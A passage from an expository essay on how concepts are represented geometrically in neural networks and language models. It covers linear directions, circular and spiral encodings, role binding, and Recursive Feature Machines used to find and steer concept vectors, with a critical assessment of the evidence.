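Nava and Wyart proved that the leading splits come in this order, from coarse to fine, if the excess is positive and decreases with distance. They found the predicted pattern in the word vectors of both Word2Vec and Gemma 2B. Seven random vectors would also be nearly orthogonal but would not have this order, so the order is much better evidence of learning than the orthogonality was. The pattern also makes it less likely that language models need a special mechanism for hierarchies.

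Because the last two rows are tied, the data determine the plane containing both splits but not the two directions within it. The same is true of tied eigenvalues in a fixed kernel.

The way a model computes its output can also favour straight lines. Suppose that whatever in a text raises the odds of "queen" over "king" raises the odds of "woman" over "man" by the same factor. A model that gets these odds right must satisfy

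$$(w_{\text{queen}}-w_{\text{king}})\cdot h(x)=(w_{\text{woman}}-w_{\text{man}})\cdot h(x)$$

for every text $x$. If the representations $h(x)$ span the whole space, the two differences must be equal. Jiang and colleagues (2024) developed a theory along these lines. They argue that softmax and the usual training loss promote linear structure, together with the tendency of gradient descent to settle on particular solutions among the many that fit. Like the causal inner product, the theory covers only the last layer.

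This explanation is incomplete, because some of the relations that a model has learned are more linear than others. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single matrix $W$ and offset $b$ can turn a middle-layer representation of a subject, such as a country, into the last-layer representation of the matching object, such as its capital. This tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, and to fail for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models can learn both kinds of relation well, so a model may know a relation that fails the linear test. The link between frequency and linearity is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that changing the frequency alone would change how linear a relation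 is.

### Circles, spirals and lengths

Some concepts have an order that doesn't fit on a line. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Neighboring days are therefore about 51° apart. A linear probe can still pick out any single day. Monday, for example, scores 1 along its own direction, while Sunday and Tuesday score only 0.62.

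"One day later" has no single direction, however. If Monday is at $(1,0)$ and Tuesday at $(0.62,0.78)$, the difference is $(-0.38,0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday, at $(-0.90,0.43)$, gives $(-1.28,1.22)$, which is still closer to Thursday than to any other day. Moving forward one day requires rotating the point by 51°. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle by moving the representation of one day to the position of another, leaving everything outside the circle's plane unchanged. The models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday shifted accordingly. This is evidence that the models use the plane as a unit rather than any one direction in it.

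Word statistics could also produce circles. If the excess co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the leading eigenvectors that vary over the year are a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work that derives circles for months and maps for cities this way.

For numbers in two-digit addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a spiral in three language models. A spiral combines a line with a circle. For example, the point

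$$\big(n,\ \cos(2\pi n/10),\ \sin(2\pi n/10)\big)$$

gives the size of the number in its first coordinate and the last digit in the other two, so that 27 and 37 differ only in the first. Size has a direction here, but the last digit needs a plane. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral for the periodic table in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.

A third arrangement uses the length of a vector. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found it in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single running representation. The networks marked an item's position by its magnitude, in layers like those of an onion. A one-dimensional version shows the consequences. Let A be $+1$ and B be $-1$, and multiply the second item by 0.1 before adding it to the first:

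| Sequence | BB | BA | AB | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The same direction encodes both items, at different scales. The sign gives the first item. The second alternates between B and A along the line, so no single threshold can recover it. To read the second item, one has to find the first, subtract its contribution and enlarge what is left.

These counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis are only weak evidence against a linear representation of "dog", which isn't periodic or numerical. But the order of words in a sentence creates a difficulty for any concept, including "dog".

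### The dog that chases and the dog that runs away

If a network represented a sentence by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks instead bind each word to its role in the sentence:

$$h=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b.$$

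Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, and $f_i\otimes r_i$ is the table of all products of their coordinates. The matrix $W$ and offset $b$ turn the sum of these tables into an ordinary representation.

Let "dog" be $(1,0)$ and "cat" $(0,1)$, and let the chaser's role be $(1,0)$ and the role of the chased $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\text{dogs chase cats}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{cats chase dogs}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

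Multiplying either table by the chaser's role vector returns the word for the chaser. "Dog as chaser" occupies the upper left corner and "dog as chased" the upper right, so their vectors are perpendicular. In general, before $W$ acts, the cosine between them equals the cosine between the two role vectors. A probe can still detect whether a sentence contains a dog by adding up the top row, but adding that probe's vector to the representation would add some of "dog" to both roles.

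Binding can represent 50,000 words in 20 roles with 50,020 vectors. The simpler account could also represent them by treating "dog as chaser" and "dog as chased" as two unrelated concepts, but it would need a million vectors. McCoy and colleagues tested the difference by fitting their formula to sentences in which some words, such as "scientist", never appeared as the subject. The formula then correctly predicted the representations of sentences in which those words were the subject, which a list of unrelated vectors couldn't do.

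They also used the formula to edit representations. After they moved "clever" from one role to another, a network that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. They report that the formula gave good approximations in seven language models, and they tested one of these, GPT-OSS, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found that such a formula explained 94% of the variance in the representations of small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers. The networks still gave the right answer 99.97% of the time when the formula's output replaced their own representations. For language models reading sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 60% of the variance. Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves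 and used only this type of sentence. A model may bind words to roles less neatly in ordinary text, where the roles aren't always clear.

Binding is compatible with the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, because each word-role pair still has a fixed vector. The formula also explains why vector analogies work, since replacing one subject with another adds the same vector, $W\big((f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})\otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$, whatever the rest of the sentence is. In ModernBERT, a model for representing text, the changes produced by such replacements had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other across sentences.

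### The four tests

In Gemma, the representations of animal words share a component that also appears in animal words not used to fit it, so "animal" can be read from the representations. The same is probably true of "dog", but this is harder to test because few words refer specifically to dogs. In whole sentences, the signal a probe detects for "dog" may be a sum over several roles.

The perpendicular steps from animal to mammal to dog also appear with untrained word vectors, so they fail the second test. The order in which the splits appear passes that test, and Nava and Wyart can derive this order from the training text. The frequency effect that Merullo and colleagues found also suggests that training data determine which relations become linear.

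Steering in the last layer is weak evidence that a model uses a concept's direction, because the output there is a linear function of the representation. The interventions on weekdays and roles are stronger evidence. In both, the successful edit was more specific than adding one vector for a concept. The weekday edit moved a point around a circle, and the role edit moved a word from one role to another.

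On the fourth test, whitening gives all models with the same output the same angles between word vectors, but separately trained models don't have the same output. The same splits come first in Word2Vec and Gemma, although the models differ in architecture and size. This is evidence that the arrangement of concepts recurs across models and, where splits tie, that the subspace does too. None of these studies trained the same language model twice to check whether "dog" would get the same direction.

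## Kernel machines that learn their own directions

A lazy network and a support vector machine with a fixed kernel can both learn a direction for their label, but neither learns a new representation, because training doesn't change the kernel. But a kernel machine can adapt its kernel by fitting the labels, finding the input directions its predictions depend on, stretching the input along those directions, and fitting again.

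### The average gradient outer product

Let $f$ be any differentiable predictor, such as a fitted kernel machine that gives photographs a score for "dog". Its gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of the input. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) over $n$ examples is the matrix

$$M=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

For any unit vector $v$, the number $v^\top Mv$ is the average of $(v\cdot\nabla f(x_i))^2$, the squared rate at which the score changes along $v$. The predictor is therefore most sensitive to changes along the top eigenvector of $M$.

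In the simplest case, the score depends on a single direction $u$, so that $f(x)=g(u\cdot x)$ for some function $g$. The chain rule gives $\nabla f(x)=g'(u\cdot x)\,u$, and hence

$$M=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g'(u\cdot x_i)^2\Big)\,uu^\top .$$

This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is $u$, however curved $g$ is. Averaging the gradients themselves would be simpler, but they can cancel, for example when $g(s)=s^2$ and the data are symmetric around zero. Their outer products don't cancel, but they lose the sign, because $u$ and $-u$ give the same matrix. Labels are therefore needed to tell which of the two points towards "dog".

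For the XOR label $f(x)=x_1x_2$ on the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$, the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$ and the AGOP $M$ is the identity matrix. Its two eigenvalues are equal, so it identifies the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$ but favors no direction within it. This is correct, because whether the inputs agree depends equally on both.

### Recursive Feature Machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, built a learning algorithm from this matrix, called the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It uses a Laplace kernel with $M$ inside the distance:

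$$K_M(x,z)=\exp\Big(-\gamma\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)}\Big).$$

This is the ordinary Laplace kernel applied to the rescaled inputs $M^{1/2}x$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, which makes the kernel an ordinary one.
2. Fit kernel regression to the labels.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor on the training examples, and use it as the new $M$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds.

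The AGOP can reveal the important directions even when the predictions are mostly noise. Take the earlier problem in which the label is $x_1x_2$ and the other 998 coordinates are irrelevant, and let every coordinate be $\pm1$. Suppose the first fit gives the product $x_1x_2$ a coefficient $a$, and each of the other 499,499 products a random coefficient of size $b$. Each coordinate appears in only 999 products, so only those contribute to its entry on the diagonal of $M$. The entry is about $a^2+998b^2$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $999b^2$ for every other coordinate.

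If $a^2=999b^2$, the true product accounts for only 0.2% of the variance in the predictions, yet the entries of $M$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are twice as large as the rest. With the kernel $(x\cdot z)^2$, the rescaling would then make the eigenvalue of $x_1x_2$ four times as large as that of a product of two irrelevant coordinates. The next fit captures more of $x_1x_2$, which further increases the entries for $x_1$ and $x_2$ relative to the rest. If $a$ is much smaller, the irrelevant coordinates obscure its effect on $M$, and the process may never start.

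Radhakrishnan and colleagues show a similar effect with images. They took 500 photographs of airplanes and 53 of trucks, and drew a small star in the upper left corner of each, white for one class and black for the other. An RFM classified all the training images correctly from the first round, but only 55.8% of a balanced test set. After further rounds, the weight in $M$ was on the star's pixels and test accuracy reached 100%. The test accuracy of a neural network trained on the same images rose from about 80% to 99.4%, long after the network had fitted nearly all of them.

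### Accuracy on tables of data

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the RFM with other methods on 121 classification problems whose inputs are rows of a table, with about 29 columns on average.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.4% |
| Fixed Laplace kernel | 83.8% |
| Fixed neural tangent kernel | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 81.8% |
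| Neural network | 79.4% |

The fixed Laplace kernel is the RFM without step 3, so learning $M$ improved the result by 1.6 percentage points. The gain tended to be larger on the larger data sets. But the neural network, which can also learn features, did worse than every fixed kernel in the table. Good predictions on problems like these evidently don't depend much on learning a representation. We can infer little from this comparison about photographs, where deep networks have a large advantage.

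### Do a network's weights line up with the AGOP?

Let $W$ be the weight matrix of one layer in a trained, fully connected neural network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also propose that $W^\top W$, which describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input, is proportional to the AGOP of the network with respect to that input. They call this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer). If it holds, training a network by gradient descent produces the same kind of matrix that the RFM computes explicitly.

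Their best-known example is a network trained to tell whether a face in a photograph is wearing glasses. The diagonal of $W^\top W$ for the first layer, displayed as an image, has no recognizable pattern before training but shows a pair of glasses afterwards. A second network whose first layer kept its random weights fitted the training photographs equally well but made far more errors on new ones.

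For four other labels on the same face dataset, such as "smiling" and "necktie", the correlation between the entries of the first layer's $W^\top W$ and the AGOP was between 0.970 and 0.998. For networks with five hidden layers trained on the 121 tabular problems, the median correlations were above 0.85. The trained matrices were consistently less similar to the untrained ones than to the AGOP. The researchers started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing $W^\top W$, and both choices make a close match more likely.

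Part of the agreement is guaranteed. Let $v(x)$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's values $Wx$, before the nonlinearity. By the chain rule, $\nabla f(x)=W^\top v(x)$, and therefore

$$\text{AGOP}=W^\top V\,W,\qquad V=\frac1n\sum_i v(x_i)\,v(x_i)^\top .$$

The AGOP is zero along any direction that $W$ maps to zero, and it is exactly proportional to $W^\top W$ if $V$ is a multiple of the identity. That happens when the later layers are, on average, equally sensitive to every neuron and treat the neurons independently.

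The main theorem of Radhakrishnan and colleagues assumes that the later layers have random weights and become infinitely wide, and that the inputs are normally distributed. It holds for any matrix $W$, including one that has never been trained. The weights can therefore line up with the AGOP even if the network has learned nothing, so alignment alone is not evidence of feature learning. Their other proofs do involve training, but under narrow conditions. For example, if only the first layer learns, starts at zero and sees a single example $x$, then $W^\top W$ and the AGOP are both multiples of $xx^\top$.

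Strict proportionality also fails in a simple network that does learn. Let $f(x)=W_2W_1x$ have several outputs, and add up the outer products over the outputs, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues do. If training starts from very small weights and takes very small steps, $W_2^\top W_2$ stays practically equal to $W_1W_1^\top$. Substituting this for $V$ gives

$$\text{AGOP}=W_1^\top W_1W_1^\top W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^2 .$$

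Suppose that the network learns to multiply the first of two inputs by 4 and to leave the second unchanged. Then $W_1^\top W_1$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, while the AGOP has eigenvalues 16 and 1. The two matrices have the same directions in the same order, but give them different relative importance. The directions matter more for whether a concept has a direction, and the high correlations are reasonably good evidence that the two matrices share them in fully connected networks.

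Later work has found an alignment that would make the AGOP less informative. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose gradients at each training example $x_i$ are multiples of $x_i$. It proves that, when the examples are sparse enough to be fitted independently, such a classifier minimises the training loss under a limit on the size of the gradients and offsets. In the paper's experiments, this alignment became stronger with larger networks and weaker with more augmented training images. If it were exact, the AGOP would be a weighted average of the matrices $x_ix_i^\top$, and its top eigenvector would mostly reflect how the inputs vary rather than which of their properties determines the label. This doesn't contradict the ansatz, since $W^\top W$ could have the same form, but a direction found by the AGOP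 need not be a concept.

Even an informative direction may belong to the wrong concept. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick, with 90.8% test accuracy, and found that both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by under 4%, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27%. The AGOP correctly showed what the network was using, probably eye make-up or something else that goes with lipstick.

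### A dog can be anywhere in the picture

Glasses show up in $M$ because the faces in these photographs are all in roughly the same position. Similarly, the star was always in the same corner. A dog can be anywhere in an image, so a single rescaling of the pixels is much less useful for detecting one.

Suppose that the training set contains every greyscale photograph in every position, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. Shifting two photographs together only reorders their pixels, so the distance between them stays the same. The fitted predictor is unique, so it gives a photograph and its shifted copy the same score. The entry of $M$ for two pixels therefore depends only on the distance and direction between them. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves across the image, whether the label is "dog" or is chosen at random for each photograph. The label can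 change only the waves' eigenvalues. The waves come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue, so they are identifiable only up to a rotation within each pair.

The argument does not need photographs. In modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, the input can have one axis for every value of the first number and one for every value of the second. Adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the answer the same. With training pairs spread evenly over all the combinations, $M$ again has waves as eigenvectors, this time over the numbers. Here the waves are useful, because

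$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b,$$

so a predictor can build the answer from products of waves. Each number gets a position on a circle, as the days of the week do in language models, and the data identify the plane of the circle but no direction within it.

Another, more basic limitation is that the rescaled input $M^{1/2}x$ is a linear function of the pixels, so any direction in the rescaled space corresponds to a direction in the original one. If no weighted sum of pixels separates dogs from other things, no choice of $M$ will produce one. The kernel machine can still recognise dogs because its kernel is nonlinear, but then the direction for "dog" lies in the kernel's feature space, where every labelling already had a direction before $M$ was learned.

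### Patches and layers

Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that their machine learns only the kind of feature that a network's first layer learns, and they suggest extending the method to other architectures, such as convolutional networks. To handle position, one can compute the gradients with respect to small patches of the image and average over positions as well as photographs. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, $M$ then has only 27 rows. The kernel rescales every patch with the same matrix, so a direction for an edge or a bit of fur works anywhere in the image, much like a convolutional filter.

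To get from fur to dogs, the machine needs layers. After learning $M$, it can pass $M^{1/2}x$ through a nonlinearity, treat the result as a new input and start again. The XOR problem shows what this adds. The first round finds the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose that the next layer computes

$$h=\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\ \text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2),\ \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\ \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\big).$$

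| Input | $h$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | −1 |

The label is now $\tfrac12(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$. If the second machine learns this function, its AGOP has a single direction, $(1,1,-1,-1)$, so the concept that had only a plane in the input has a line in the second layer.

In this example, someone chose the four sums in advance. A layered kernel machine could use many random sums and use the next $M$ to select among them, whereas a deep network adjusts the sums themselves. A layered machine that trains one layer at a time also works only if each layer's predictor is at least slightly better than noise. If an intermediate concept, such as a snout, helps only when combined with concepts from a later layer, the first layer's AGOP may give it no weight.

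### Concept vectors from language models

A kernel machine can avoid the problem by starting from a deep network's representations instead of the raw input. Several of the RFM's inventors did this for 512 concepts in a study published in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. The concepts fell into five classes: fears (such as of marriage or buttons), fields of expertise, moods, favourite places, and personas (such as Ada Lovelace).

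Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) describe the method in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. Half of the 400 prompts begin with an instruction, such as one to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and half do not. At each layer, an RFM learns to distinguish the two groups using the representation of one token (a word or part of a word) near the end of the prompt. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the RFM's AGOP, with its sign chosen to fit the labels. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's representations while the model generates its answer.

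They compared five ways of finding the vector, using the 512 concepts and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the steered answers to five questions expressed the concept, and for each question they counted the best result across several steering strengths.

| Method | Token used in the original study | Token chosen by attention | Chosen token and graded labels |
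|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.1% | 74.4% | not given |
| Largest variation among differences (PCA) | 40.9% | 73.8% | not given |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | not given |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

The second column of results uses the token at each layer that attends most to the instruction, meaning its representation draws most heavily on those words. The last column also replaces the label 1 with the amount of attention, which varies by prompt.

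The RFM had the highest average in every column, but the method mattered less than the data. With the better tokens, the RFM beat a plain difference of means by four points, while changing the token raised the RFM's score by 29 points. Graded labels raised linear regression's score by 33 points, which put it above the RFM's score without them. For fears, the difference of means did slightly better than the RFM, and for moods all five methods scored over 96%. But on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with the original number of prompts, graded labels lowered the RFM's score from 83.0% to 72.5%.

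These results also show that a "concept vector" is sensitive to the method used to find it. A poor choice of token can make a concept seem to have no usable direction. Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer the model towards only about 10% of the fears using the token from the original study, but 75% using another token from the same prompts.

### How much depends on the direction

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tested RFM directions on 11 other tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and answering in C++. They used four language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also tried varying the steering strength by replacing the fixed strength at each layer with $c\cdot h+c_0$, where $h$ is the current representation, and learned $c$ and $c_0$ from ten examples of the desired behaviour.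 For detection, they projected the representation of each prompt's last token onto the direction and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting number. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from their figures.

| Direction | Steering, fixed strength | Steering, learned strength | Detection, average layer | Detection, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66% | 79% | 95% | 99% |
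| Logistic regression | 68% | 76% | not given | not given |
| Difference of means | 67% | 76% | not given | not given |
| Random direction | 29% | 62% | 67% | 91% |
| One neuron | 25% | 61% | 67% | 90% |

At a fixed strength, the RFM direction was not the best on any of the four models. With learned strengths, it was the best on three and tied on the fourth. Each task had only 50 test prompts, so differences of two or three points don't mean much.

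With a learned strength, the random directions steered almost as well on average as RFM directions did with a fixed strength. Much of the control must therefore come from $c$, which sets when and how strongly the direction is applied, and from how later layers respond. Successful steering with a learned strength is thus weak evidence that the direction represents the concept.

The RFM's detection scores average 95%, compared with 67% for a random direction, so the RFM does find something specific. But at the best layer, even a random direction scores 91%. Projecting onto a random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions shrinks both the distance between the means of two groups and the scatter within each group by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Most directions will therefore separate the groups if their means are far apart compared with the total scatter. Telling a request for C++ from a request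 for Python is presumably an easy task of this kind, and picking the best layer afterwards raises the score further.

The table has no detection scores for the linear methods, so the RFM's scores are only weak evidence about whether a kernel machine was needed. The steering results suggest that it wasn't needed for most concepts, since a difference of means, which uses no kernel, usually worked almost as well. The deep network had already arranged the prompts so that a single direction nearly separated them.

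A kernel machine could matter more when the concept has no single direction. If the tiger and the zebra are at opposite corners of a square, an RFM could learn to recognise stripes, but its AGOP would be a multiple of the identity, so its top eigenvector would be arbitrary. Adding that eigenvector to the lion's representation might not produce stripes. The largest eigenvalue's share of the sum of the eigenvalues can help detect this problem, since it is 100% for a concept with one direction and 50% in this example.

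### The four tests

An RFM can detect a concept from pixels using a single direction if the evidence is always in the same place, as with the star. Its directions detect concepts very well in a language model's representations.

An RFM passes the second test, which a support vector machine with a fixed kernel failed, because the labels change $M$ and therefore the feature space. But an RFM learns only about its own label, so one trained to recognize dogs gives weight to grass only if its dog score depends on grass. When the input is a language model's representation, the test applies to the language model instead, and the right comparison would be with an untrained language model.

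The third test also means something different when the RFM is trained on a language model's representations. On raw inputs, the AGOP measures what the RFM itself uses, as replacing the eyes confirmed for the lipstick network. The AGOP still measures only what the added RFM uses when the inputs are a language model's representations. The evidence on whether the language model itself uses the direction comes from the steering experiments. Those with a fixed strength are more convincing, because random directions mostly failed in them.

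Two runs of an RFM on the same data give the same directions because every step has a unique result and $M$ always starts as the identity. A different starting matrix can give different directions. The gradient of $K_M$ contains a factor of $M$, so a direction with zero weight in one round has zero weight in every later one. Suppose that two coordinates are always equal and either one determines the label. Starting from the identity, the RFM gives them equal weight, but starting from a matrix that gives the second zero weight, it uses only the first and fits the labels just as well. When several solutions fit the data, the starting matrix can therefore determine which one the RFM finds, as it did for archetypal sparse autoencoders.

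If a network's representations rotate, the RFM's directions rotate with them. But stretching or shearing the representations can change which directions the RFM finds, as it can for a support vector machine used as a probe. An RFM may therefore find different directions in two networks with identical outputs.
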